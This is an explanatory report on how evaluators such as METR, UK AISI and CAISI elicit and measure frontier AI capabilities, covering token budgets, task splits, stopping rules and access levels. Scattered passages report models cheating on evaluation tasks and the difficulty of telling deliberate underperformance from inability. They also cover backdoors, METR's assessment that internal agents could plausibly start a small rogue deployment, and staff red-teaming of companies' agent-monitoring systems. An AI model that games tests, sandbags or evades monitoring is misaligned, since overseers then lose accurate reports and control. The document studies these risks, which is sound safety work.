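METR had three reasons not to change the main figure. Removing the seven tasks also raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. The correction was small next to the margin of error, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. And METR called the check "a highly biased procedure" because METR had investigated only failed runs. The 2024 scheme is biased in the same direction, because its evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best score but look into successes only if something seems wrong. In the example of 20 runs, they would examine the 12 failures but could easily miss a grading error among the 8 successes.

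In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that its standard methodology counts cheating attempts as failures. METR had already lowered its main figure for Codex-Max to account for cheating, but had not raised it to account for broken tasks. The 2024 rules, by contrast, made it easy to raise a score and hard to lower one. The newer figures are therefore better evidence of what a model has done, but weaker evidence of the most it could do.

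For Codex-Max, METR also allowed for missed ability by projecting the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead, which gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so an extra 46 minutes from broken tasks did not change its conclusion. But the gap between the estimates and 20 hours shrinks as models improve. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11.3 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours. A 28% correction would add about three hours to that estimate, and the margin already extends well past 20. For models at this level, the treatment of spurious failures could affect METR's conclusion.

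METR also looked for a better scaffold for Codex-Max, trying Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and a simple scaffold that condenses the agent's history when it grows too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and Codex gave a horizon of less than an hour. METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and it noted that the simple scaffold had received much less work than its own, so the comparison partly reflected differences in effort. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Checking with the developer is sensible because it is the team most likely to know whether others could easily do better, but METR did not verify the assurance independently.

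### Keeping the tuning out of the result

Tuning and testing on the same tasks can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 67% on average, 17 points above the true rate through luck alone. Trying more prompts increases the inflation, so the more effort testers put into elicitation, the more they need a separate set of tasks for the final score.

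AISI was already separating the tasks it used for elicitation from those it used for testing in 2024. METR suggested that evaluators tune on the public part of its task collection and test on the part it had not published. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the tasks three ways, and refers readers to AISI's protocol for the details:

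- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which evaluators do not look at until tuning is over.

No item may appear in more than one set. The Network also wants evaluators to check that their results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores, in case the model is running in a degraded form. With five items or fewer, this check can catch only large faults.

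Splitting the benchmark makes the result less precise because fewer questions are left for evaluation. An evaluator might divide 120 questions into 3 for exploration, 93 for tuning and 24 for evaluation. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of questions. For a score of 50% on 24 questions, it is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. With all 120 questions, the standard error would be under 5 points. Comparisons between models are even less precise. Two models tested on separate sets of 24 questions would have to differ by about 28 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Using the same questions for both models helps because neither gets an easier set.

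A larger evaluation set would give a more precise score but leave fewer items for tuning, so testers would be more likely to choose a prompt that had just been lucky. With 93 tuning items, the best of the ten equally good prompts would score about 8 points above its true rate, compared with about 17 points with 20 items. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The 600-question chemistry benchmark that CAISI built with Scale AI would have 120 evaluation questions even at 20%, and testers wouldn't need all of the remaining 480 for tuning.

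Agent tests are much harder to split. The Network's guidance mostly doesn't cover them, although the Network believes many of its practices apply. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so an evaluation set of 20–30% would hold 8 to 12, with a standard error of 14 to 18 percentage points at a 50% score. The Last Ones is a single simulated company network, so evaluators who wanted to tune a scaffold without using the test itself would need another simulated network, which AISI or someone else would first have to build.

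METR's repairs on the test tasks are not fully consistent with this separation. The testers don't tune on those tasks beforehand, but they do change the result after reading the runs. METR can answer that the fix for a spurious failure works almost everywhere, so repairing it doesn't fit the score to the particular test. METR can't make that argument for tradeoffs, because their fixes by definition may help on one task and hurt on another. In the example of 20 runs, 60% is therefore more defensible as the model's score than 75%.

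### Stopping the runs

UK AISI has published a stopping rule for a different problem, which is when to stop repeating test runs. Its *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free software tool that applies the rule, in 2026. Evaluators normally fix the number of repetitions in advance, so they repeat tasks whose results are already clear as often as those that remain uncertain. With optstop, they stop sampling a task or group of tasks when the range of plausible values for the score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the runs continue up to the planned maximum.

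In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. AISI expects smaller savings in tests that plan fewer runs. The main danger in stopping early is missing a rare success, which may be what a test for a dangerous ability is meant to find, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

METR's 2024 example protocol has a comparable rule, tied to risk. To show that a model is below a danger threshold, an evaluator reruns all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early. Otherwise, the evaluator treats the model as above the threshold. This means that whoever wants to call the model safe has to resolve the uncertainty first, while optstop is designed to give a precise estimate whatever the score.

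Neither rule settles how much elicitation is enough. If the scaffold suits the model badly, optstop will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity for less money, although evaluators can spend the savings on a better scaffold. AISI's post on its protocol has no equivalent of METR's top five causes, and as of 26 October 2026 its blog listed no newer elicitation protocol. AISI's teams may well have internal rules about when to move on.

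### What the calendar allows

In practice, the time available often determines how much effort evaluators put in. In October 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing, designed partly to cope with the short periods it gets with a model before release.

Tier 1 consists of automated tests that cover many areas quickly. AISI acknowledges that these tests have low accuracy and that it has low confidence they show a model's most advanced capabilities. If they suggest a relevant increase over the best earlier models in an area of concern, AISI moves to Tier 2. There, staff tailor the elicitation by hand, develop new attack strategies and bring in some expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model directly. Tier 3 follows a significant jump in capability or a worrying result in Tier 2, and involves full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies.

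Tiered testing makes good use of scarce staff, but most of the elicitation happens only after a lightly elicited test has raised an alarm. Before anyone ran it in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1 on the Princeton tasks. A Tier 1 test with those results would have raised no alarm, so elicitation would have ended there. Tier 1 can work despite weak elicitation if the new model suits the standard setup about as well as the old ones did, because a real jump in capability would still show. AISI called it an open scientific question how far a lower tier can stand in for a higher one, and mentioned false negatives as a possible failure. It also described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal end state, so its description is evidence of what it planned.

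In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now known as CAISI, published joint reports on two models. The first (US AISI, 2024) covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its appendix includes data on how many messages the model exchanged before submitting an answer and how long its tools ran. These data measure the model's effort on the tasks but don't show how long the testers spent improving the setup. The second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), published the following month, covers OpenAI's o1. The institutes called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment, and said their methods were still evolving rapidly. They had tested a pre-release version and warned that an updated version might give different results. Elicitation work has the same limitation, since a prompt tuned to one version may work less well on the next.

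METR was short of time when it tested o1-preview, an earlier version of that model, in September 2024. It had about ten days with the model and put four days of work into adapting its scaffold. This improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR declined to put an upper limit on what the model could do. The work was unfinished by the standard of METR's own guidelines, since another team could quite predictably have raised the score. Reporting a low score without that caveat would have been misleading.

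| Work | Time | Plan or record |
|---|---|---|
| METR, example protocol, 2024 | Around a month for a small team, with a few million dollars | Plan |
| AISI, Tier 1, 2024 | A few days of tests; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting | Plan |
| AISI, Tier 2, 2024 | 1–2 weeks of tests | Plan |
| AISI, Tier 3, 2024 | Several weeks of tests | Plan |
| METR on o1-preview, 2024 | About ten days of access; four days of scaffold work | Record |
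| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, 2026 | Seven days from the model's release to publication | Record |

For later evaluations, the evidence about time is mostly indirect. METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds during its assessment of Codex-Max. AISI wrote in its post on optstop that evaluations that bring out a model's true capabilities are getting longer and more expensive, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. Some now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

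AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment a week after the model's release. Unless Moonshot gave them early access, they had only that week for testing, analysis and writing. By AISI's 2024 timetable, a week is enough for Tier 1 or perhaps a hurried Tier 2. The assessment is among the most recent evidence of how CAISI works, but readers can't tell how much of the week, if any, went into elicitation.

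Staff time is a less useful measure for much of Apollo Research's work. Apollo could use METR's standard for its tests of whether a model can deceive, since if another team easily got better deception out of the same model, that would show Apollo had stopped too soon. For its studies of how often models deceive, it makes more sense to ask whether a more realistic scenario would change the rate, as it probably would have in the experiment on o3.

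## How much compute a model is allowed

An evaluator can elicit capabilities by letting the model work for longer without changing the prompt or scaffold, which requires money rather than staff time. Researchers call the computing that a trained model does while it works on a task "inference compute" or "test-time compute". An agent rereads much of its history before each action, and that text counts towards its token budget, so it can use millions of tokens while writing fairly little.

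### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use a token budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several separate ones. In a long attempt, the agent can explore, notice its mistakes and build on what it has found. Separate attempts each start from scratch, but they help when success depends partly on luck, such as which idea the agent tries first. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 10%, five attempts give a 41% chance.

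Short attempts can't replace a long one if the task takes a lot of work. If the shortest route to a solution takes 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, even though together they use more than three times that many. To keep a long attempt going, scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI based this finding on the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. By its rough figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. Wasted effort can't explain all of this increase, because it appears even in the runs that used the fewest tokens. No model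 completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents are using more tokens. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. The difference matters for predicting whether AI work will stay affordable, but an evaluator has to raise the compute cap in either case.

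### The experiment with Irregular

In their joint experiment of March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their own hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in the agent's loop. Both used some form of compaction.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Their success rates went up by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones.

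Individual runs at AISI cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repeating runs makes an evaluation more expensive, but the total can still be small compared with the salaries of the people running the test. At AISI's average, five runs at each of 71 tasks, the number of hacking exercises in a later AISI study, would cost about $3,550 per model.

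AISI cautioned that the experiment covered only hacking and could not show exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the gain depends partly on the model. The samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, since 8% of about 70 tasks is only five or six.

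### Seven benchmarks

AISI researchers then looked at whether the effect extended beyond hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For the two hacking benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI data, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

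On the five new benchmarks, every model worked in the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right or, in the medical test, gave it a partial score. In the other half, they told it only that they had saved its answer. A separate model ended any run that kept producing the same answer.

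| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
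| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If the usual budget is a range, the gain is relative to its upper end. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks this is because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an exploit, and a model giving medical advice can't test its answers this way. AISI also considered that the models might have reached the limit of their knowledge, or that the small model used for grading might not detect further improvements. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

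The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from the upper end of the usual range. AISI reported in its blog post on the study that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but most of that improvement comes before the upper end and so isn't counted in the table. For TerminalBench, the upper end corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, which is the longest limit for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The gain of 1.3 points therefore probably understates what evaluators miss when they use the benchmark's ordinary limits.

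The researchers also checked whether each model was still improving when its tokens ran out. They counted a score as levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten on the hacking exercises at 50 million. The threshold for improvement is low, since on TerminalBench, which had 86 tasks with five runs each, two successes in the second half of the token budget would meet it.

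Splitting the same token budget between ten attempts helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. The share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can answer quickly and start again. It rose only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. If evaluators report a total token budget without saying how they divided it, a reader can't tell whether they measured one long attempt or several shorter ones.

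The scoring also favoured long runs, because a model got credit for its best answer even if it later replaced that answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes gave a good answer and then a worse one. Counting the best answer is fair for hacking, because a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, but a patient can't easily tell which of several pieces of medical advice is best.

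### Software tasks that level off

METR's results are the main evidence against assuming that more tokens always help. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation up to then. The model used them well, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. The budget was large partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action.

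In its comparison of scaffolds, METR (2026) initially allowed 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's performance had not clearly levelled off inside Claude Code, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI cited METR's results as a sign that the scaling it saw in hacking might not hold for all software tasks.

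METR's tasks may be too short to show much benefit from very large budgets. Extra tokens can raise a score only if the test contains unsolved tasks that they would help solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks. METR's experiments also used models from 2025, and AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets.

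METR runs each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Because one budget may not suit every model, it then checks whether the tokens were enough. This is a sensible precaution as long as the tasks are hard enough that a shortage of tokens would show in the results.

### What the budget does to a time horizon

To track progress over time, AISI chooses a token budget that it knows is too small. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable between years. AISI wrote that without the cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

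Even with the cap, the tasks were nearly too easy. On every attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks estimated to take over eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap.

In July, AISI nevertheless estimated horizons at 50 million tokens. For frontier models, the horizon at 80% success rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours. This sevenfold rise is close to what AISI's rough figures on task length suggest. If a thousandfold increase in tokens corresponds to a task 60 times as long, a twentyfold increase corresponds to one about six times as long. But the 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest task in AISI's collection in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

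The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. At the midpoint of each range, the horizon would grow about 280-fold in a year with the larger budget and about 25-fold with the smaller one. Neither is a safe forecast, since both trends depend on a small number of models, but a government planning its defences would reach very different conclusions depending on which it used.

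Part of the difference may come from how AISI calculated the scores at smaller budgets. It took longer runs and counted only the successes reached within a given number of tokens. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents' capability, METR pointed out that this matches a real short run only if the agent would behave the same way whatever budget it expected. An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens may explore less and answer sooner. The scores for small budgets could therefore be too low, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large budget. METR did not know how big the effect is in practice.

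### The cheapest budget and the most revealing one

AISI illustrated the risk of small budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens but might reach 30% on 50 million. Suppose success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, which is roughly what AISI found in its hacking tasks. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. With the budget *B* in millions of tokens, the success rate in percent is

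*S*(*B*) = 5 + 5.4 log₂(*B*/2).

If the line continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%, and reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million. Each further gain would take twice as many tokens as the one before.

Irregular proposed cost per success as a way to judge whether an attack makes economic sense. This is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In AISI's example, if every attempt uses its full budget and every token costs the same, the figures are:

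| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

A budget of about 3 million tokens per attempt uses the fewest tokens per success, but the model succeeds in only 8% of attempts. In practice, successful attempts stop early, which would lower the last figure to about 130 million, but the most efficient budget would still be about 3 million. An evaluator who chose that budget would miss most of what the model can do with 50 million tokens.

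On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls at first as the budget grows and then rises, because more of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. They suggested setting the budget where cost per success is lowest, to get the best estimate of capability without overspending. That makes sense for estimating what a successful attack would cost, but not for finding the limit of what a model can do. Rare successes late in long runs raise the average cost, but they may be the first evidence that a model can do something dangerous.

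An attacker might still prefer many short attempts. At 3 million tokens each, about 12 attempts would produce one success on average, using less than a quarter of the tokens needed per success at 50 million. But that average covers many tasks, including some that short attempts never solve. An attacker whose target needs more than 10 million tokens of work, as some of AISI's tasks did, would gain nothing from repeating short attempts.

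METR's July note compares several ways of reporting capability without recommending one for every purpose. A score at one fixed budget is enough if performance levels off early. If performance keeps rising, evaluators can report the gain from each increase in spending, such as the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's example. They can also report the "expenditure horizon", the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. This needs no fixed budget for the agent, but it requires measuring what people achieve at different levels of spending.

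### The budgets evaluators have used

AISI's largest published token budgets are for its cyber ranges, simulated networks such as The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, where AISI allowed 50 million tokens.

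AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three completions by the earlier version. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of that improvement came from the new version and how much was luck. GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

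AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens with some older models. At that limit, it would have recorded no complete attacks on The Last Ones by Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Even 100 million tokens did not show the full ability of the early version of Mythos Preview, which was still improving when it reached that limit.

| Evaluator | Test | Most tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking exercises, for trends over time | 2.5 million |
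| AISI | Harder hacking exercises | 50 million |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | 100 million |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5, software tasks | 8 million; 32 million in a check |
| METR | GPT-5, software tasks | 16 million |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, software tasks | 32 million |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking exercises and one software benchmark | 1 million, weighted |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000, weighted |
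| AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 100 million |

The CAISI figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from a secondary account, Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). They aren't directly comparable with AISI's because AISI counts every token equally, while CAISI weighted them. If CAISI gave little weight to text that the model rereads, a million weighted tokens could be several million by AISI's count. METR also warns against comparing raw token counts between models, because interfaces and scaffolds use tokens differently.

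CAISI's budget for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, seems to have been restrictive. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', according to a note in its text, which was reposted on Hacker News as *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. CAISI thought this was likely due to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets. But it has accepted a large budget for at least one security test, the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI.

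A small compute budget is easier to defend when the aim is to rank models, which was a large part of CAISI's purpose in evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them by their results. AISI found some support for ranking models on a small budget, because it matched each open-weight model with the same closed models at 2.5 million tokens per task as at 50 million. The ranking might hold less well for models further apart in age, because newer ones tend to gain more from extra tokens.

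Apollo Research's tests of whether a model can deceive need a large compute budget, just as hacking tests do, because a complicated deception may take many steps. In Apollo's studies of how often models deceive, a run should last about as long as the work it imitates.

On its hardest cyber tests, AISI has allowed models about three times the largest budget in METR's published evaluations of 2025. It also tests models at several budgets, and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. For measuring trends, METR has allowed more than AISI, with at least 8 million tokens for recent models compared with AISI's 2.5 million. METR may have changed its practice since then, as its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no token limit. Cheating was the main source of uncertainty in that report.

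AISI's budgets are still small compared with what a well-funded attacker could spend. A run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85, so a hundred attempts at a network would cost about $8,500. A criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily afford that, and could also let each attempt run well past the point where AISI stopped.

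## What access evaluators get to models and information

Unless a developer publishes a model's weights, it decides how long an evaluator has the model and which version the evaluator receives. A budget of 100 million tokens doesn't help much if the evaluator has only a few days, or if the model refuses half the tasks. The developer also decides how much of the model's reasoning to show the evaluator, and how much to disclose about how it trained, tested and uses the model.

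The version of a model that evaluators get matters because the public product, a pre-release snapshot and a version without safeguards can all score differently on the same test. Companies may also have stronger models that only their own staff use. An evaluator who sees only outputs often can't tell whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability, refused or failed on purpose. The raw chain of thought can help distinguish these cases. White-box access extends to the model's weights, activations (the numbers the network computes as it works) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would change its output).

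### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate dimensions. They surveyed public evaluation reports and proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They also use the levels to interpret the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

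| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs before release, raw chain of thought, versions from different points in training, a safeguard-free version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, subjects covered in training, the company's assertions about its own tests, how the filters work | Tool configurations and settings, detailed methods of the company's tests | Breakdown of the training data, design of the company's scaffolds, full internal test reports |
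| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the result |

With AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the model's responses, but can't look inside the model or change it. A version without safeguards lets the evaluator measure abilities that the public product's refusals would hide. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find mainly obvious weaknesses, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. Black-box tests are also unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

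AL2 is grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's workings. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next token, let evaluators make some measurements with far fewer queries. If a model gives the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 784 of them to estimate that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, since √(0.02 × 0.98 / 784) = 0.005. With log-probabilities, one query can give the rate directly. The reduction is smaller for a model that reasons at length before answering, because its chance of being right then depends on the reasoning, which the evaluator still has to sample.

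At AL3 the evaluator can read and alter the model's internal states while it runs, and can therefore look for abilities or intentions that never appear in the model's answers. With the company's full test reports and transcripts, the evaluator could also tell whether a low score on the company's own tests reflects a real limit or poor testing. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. They describe AL3 as experimental and write that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

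Real evaluations don't fit the levels neatly, especially those of open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports. METR produced three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone who downloads such a model can read its activations and fine-tune it with no deadline. That is AL3 access to the model, but they may learn less about its training than AL1 provides for. AISI and CAISI didn't have these advantages when they assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

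Kinds of access can partly make up for one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unable to offer more time could offer log-probabilities, so that evaluators need fewer runs. But they don't consider the kinds of access interchangeable. An evaluator with the whole training set but only black-box access might still miss a backdoor, and one with only three days won't get through a long internal report.

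### What companies gave METR

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, both running on OpenAI's servers, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and supplied a guide to help outside assessors set up Codex, its agent program. Codex-Max had done much worse in Codex than in METR's own scaffold, possibly because of a poor setup, so the guide could matter a good deal for elicitation.

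This package covers most of AL1's model access. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include fine-tuning, activations or earlier training versions. METR does not say how many days it had access, or whether it could read the railfree version's reasoning as well.

The model's cheating had made METR's own measurement unreliable, so METR relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. OpenAI's information let METR reach a conclusion that its own tests could not support, but the conclusion depended on evidence chosen by the company whose model it was evaluating.

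Anthropic gave METR API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the AL1 minimum, and METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but evaluators can hardly answer the second without information on how Anthropic's staff work.

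Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes external testing as consistent with the company's view that the model remains far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. METR, one of the external testers, called its evaluation preliminary, so its agreement adds only modest support.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was improving. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment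 but could not make it hard to shut down.

Capability tests alone could not have supported that conclusion. They might show that an agent can copy itself or cover its tracks, but whether a company would catch it depends on the company's monitoring. The AL1–AL3 scheme has little room for such information. Its four categories are training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safety measures. The closest it comes to covering a company's internal use of AI is in AL3, which includes the rules on which employees can use a system. A scheme for assessing companies would also need categories for internal use and the pace of research.

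METR has sometimes examined a company's evidence without testing the model itself. When it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in 2025, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions, and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR each revised their texts several times as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

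This kind of access can lead to serious criticism. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of that evidence through other collaborations, but a reviewer with only the public report would have had to take more of the argument on trust.

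METR has also had people test companies' internal defences directly. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October, it reported that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Even evaluators with high access may not reach a clear answer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal evidence. Anthropic kept most of the more informative parts out of the published version. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

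### AISI's and CAISI's access

Companies share models with AISI voluntarily, and the published evidence does not show that it generally gets deeper access than nonprofit evaluators do. As a government body, however, it can draw on government security expertise, and some of its tests cover weapons that governments keep secrets about.

However, evaluators had less time than the AL1 minimum in at least one case. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research each had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, about a quarter of that minimum. A week leaves little time for anything beyond AISI's automated Tier 1 tests.

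In November 2025, AISI described tests of how Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 behave when their goals might conflict with their developer's. AISI has also run cyber tests with AI companies' classifiers turned off.

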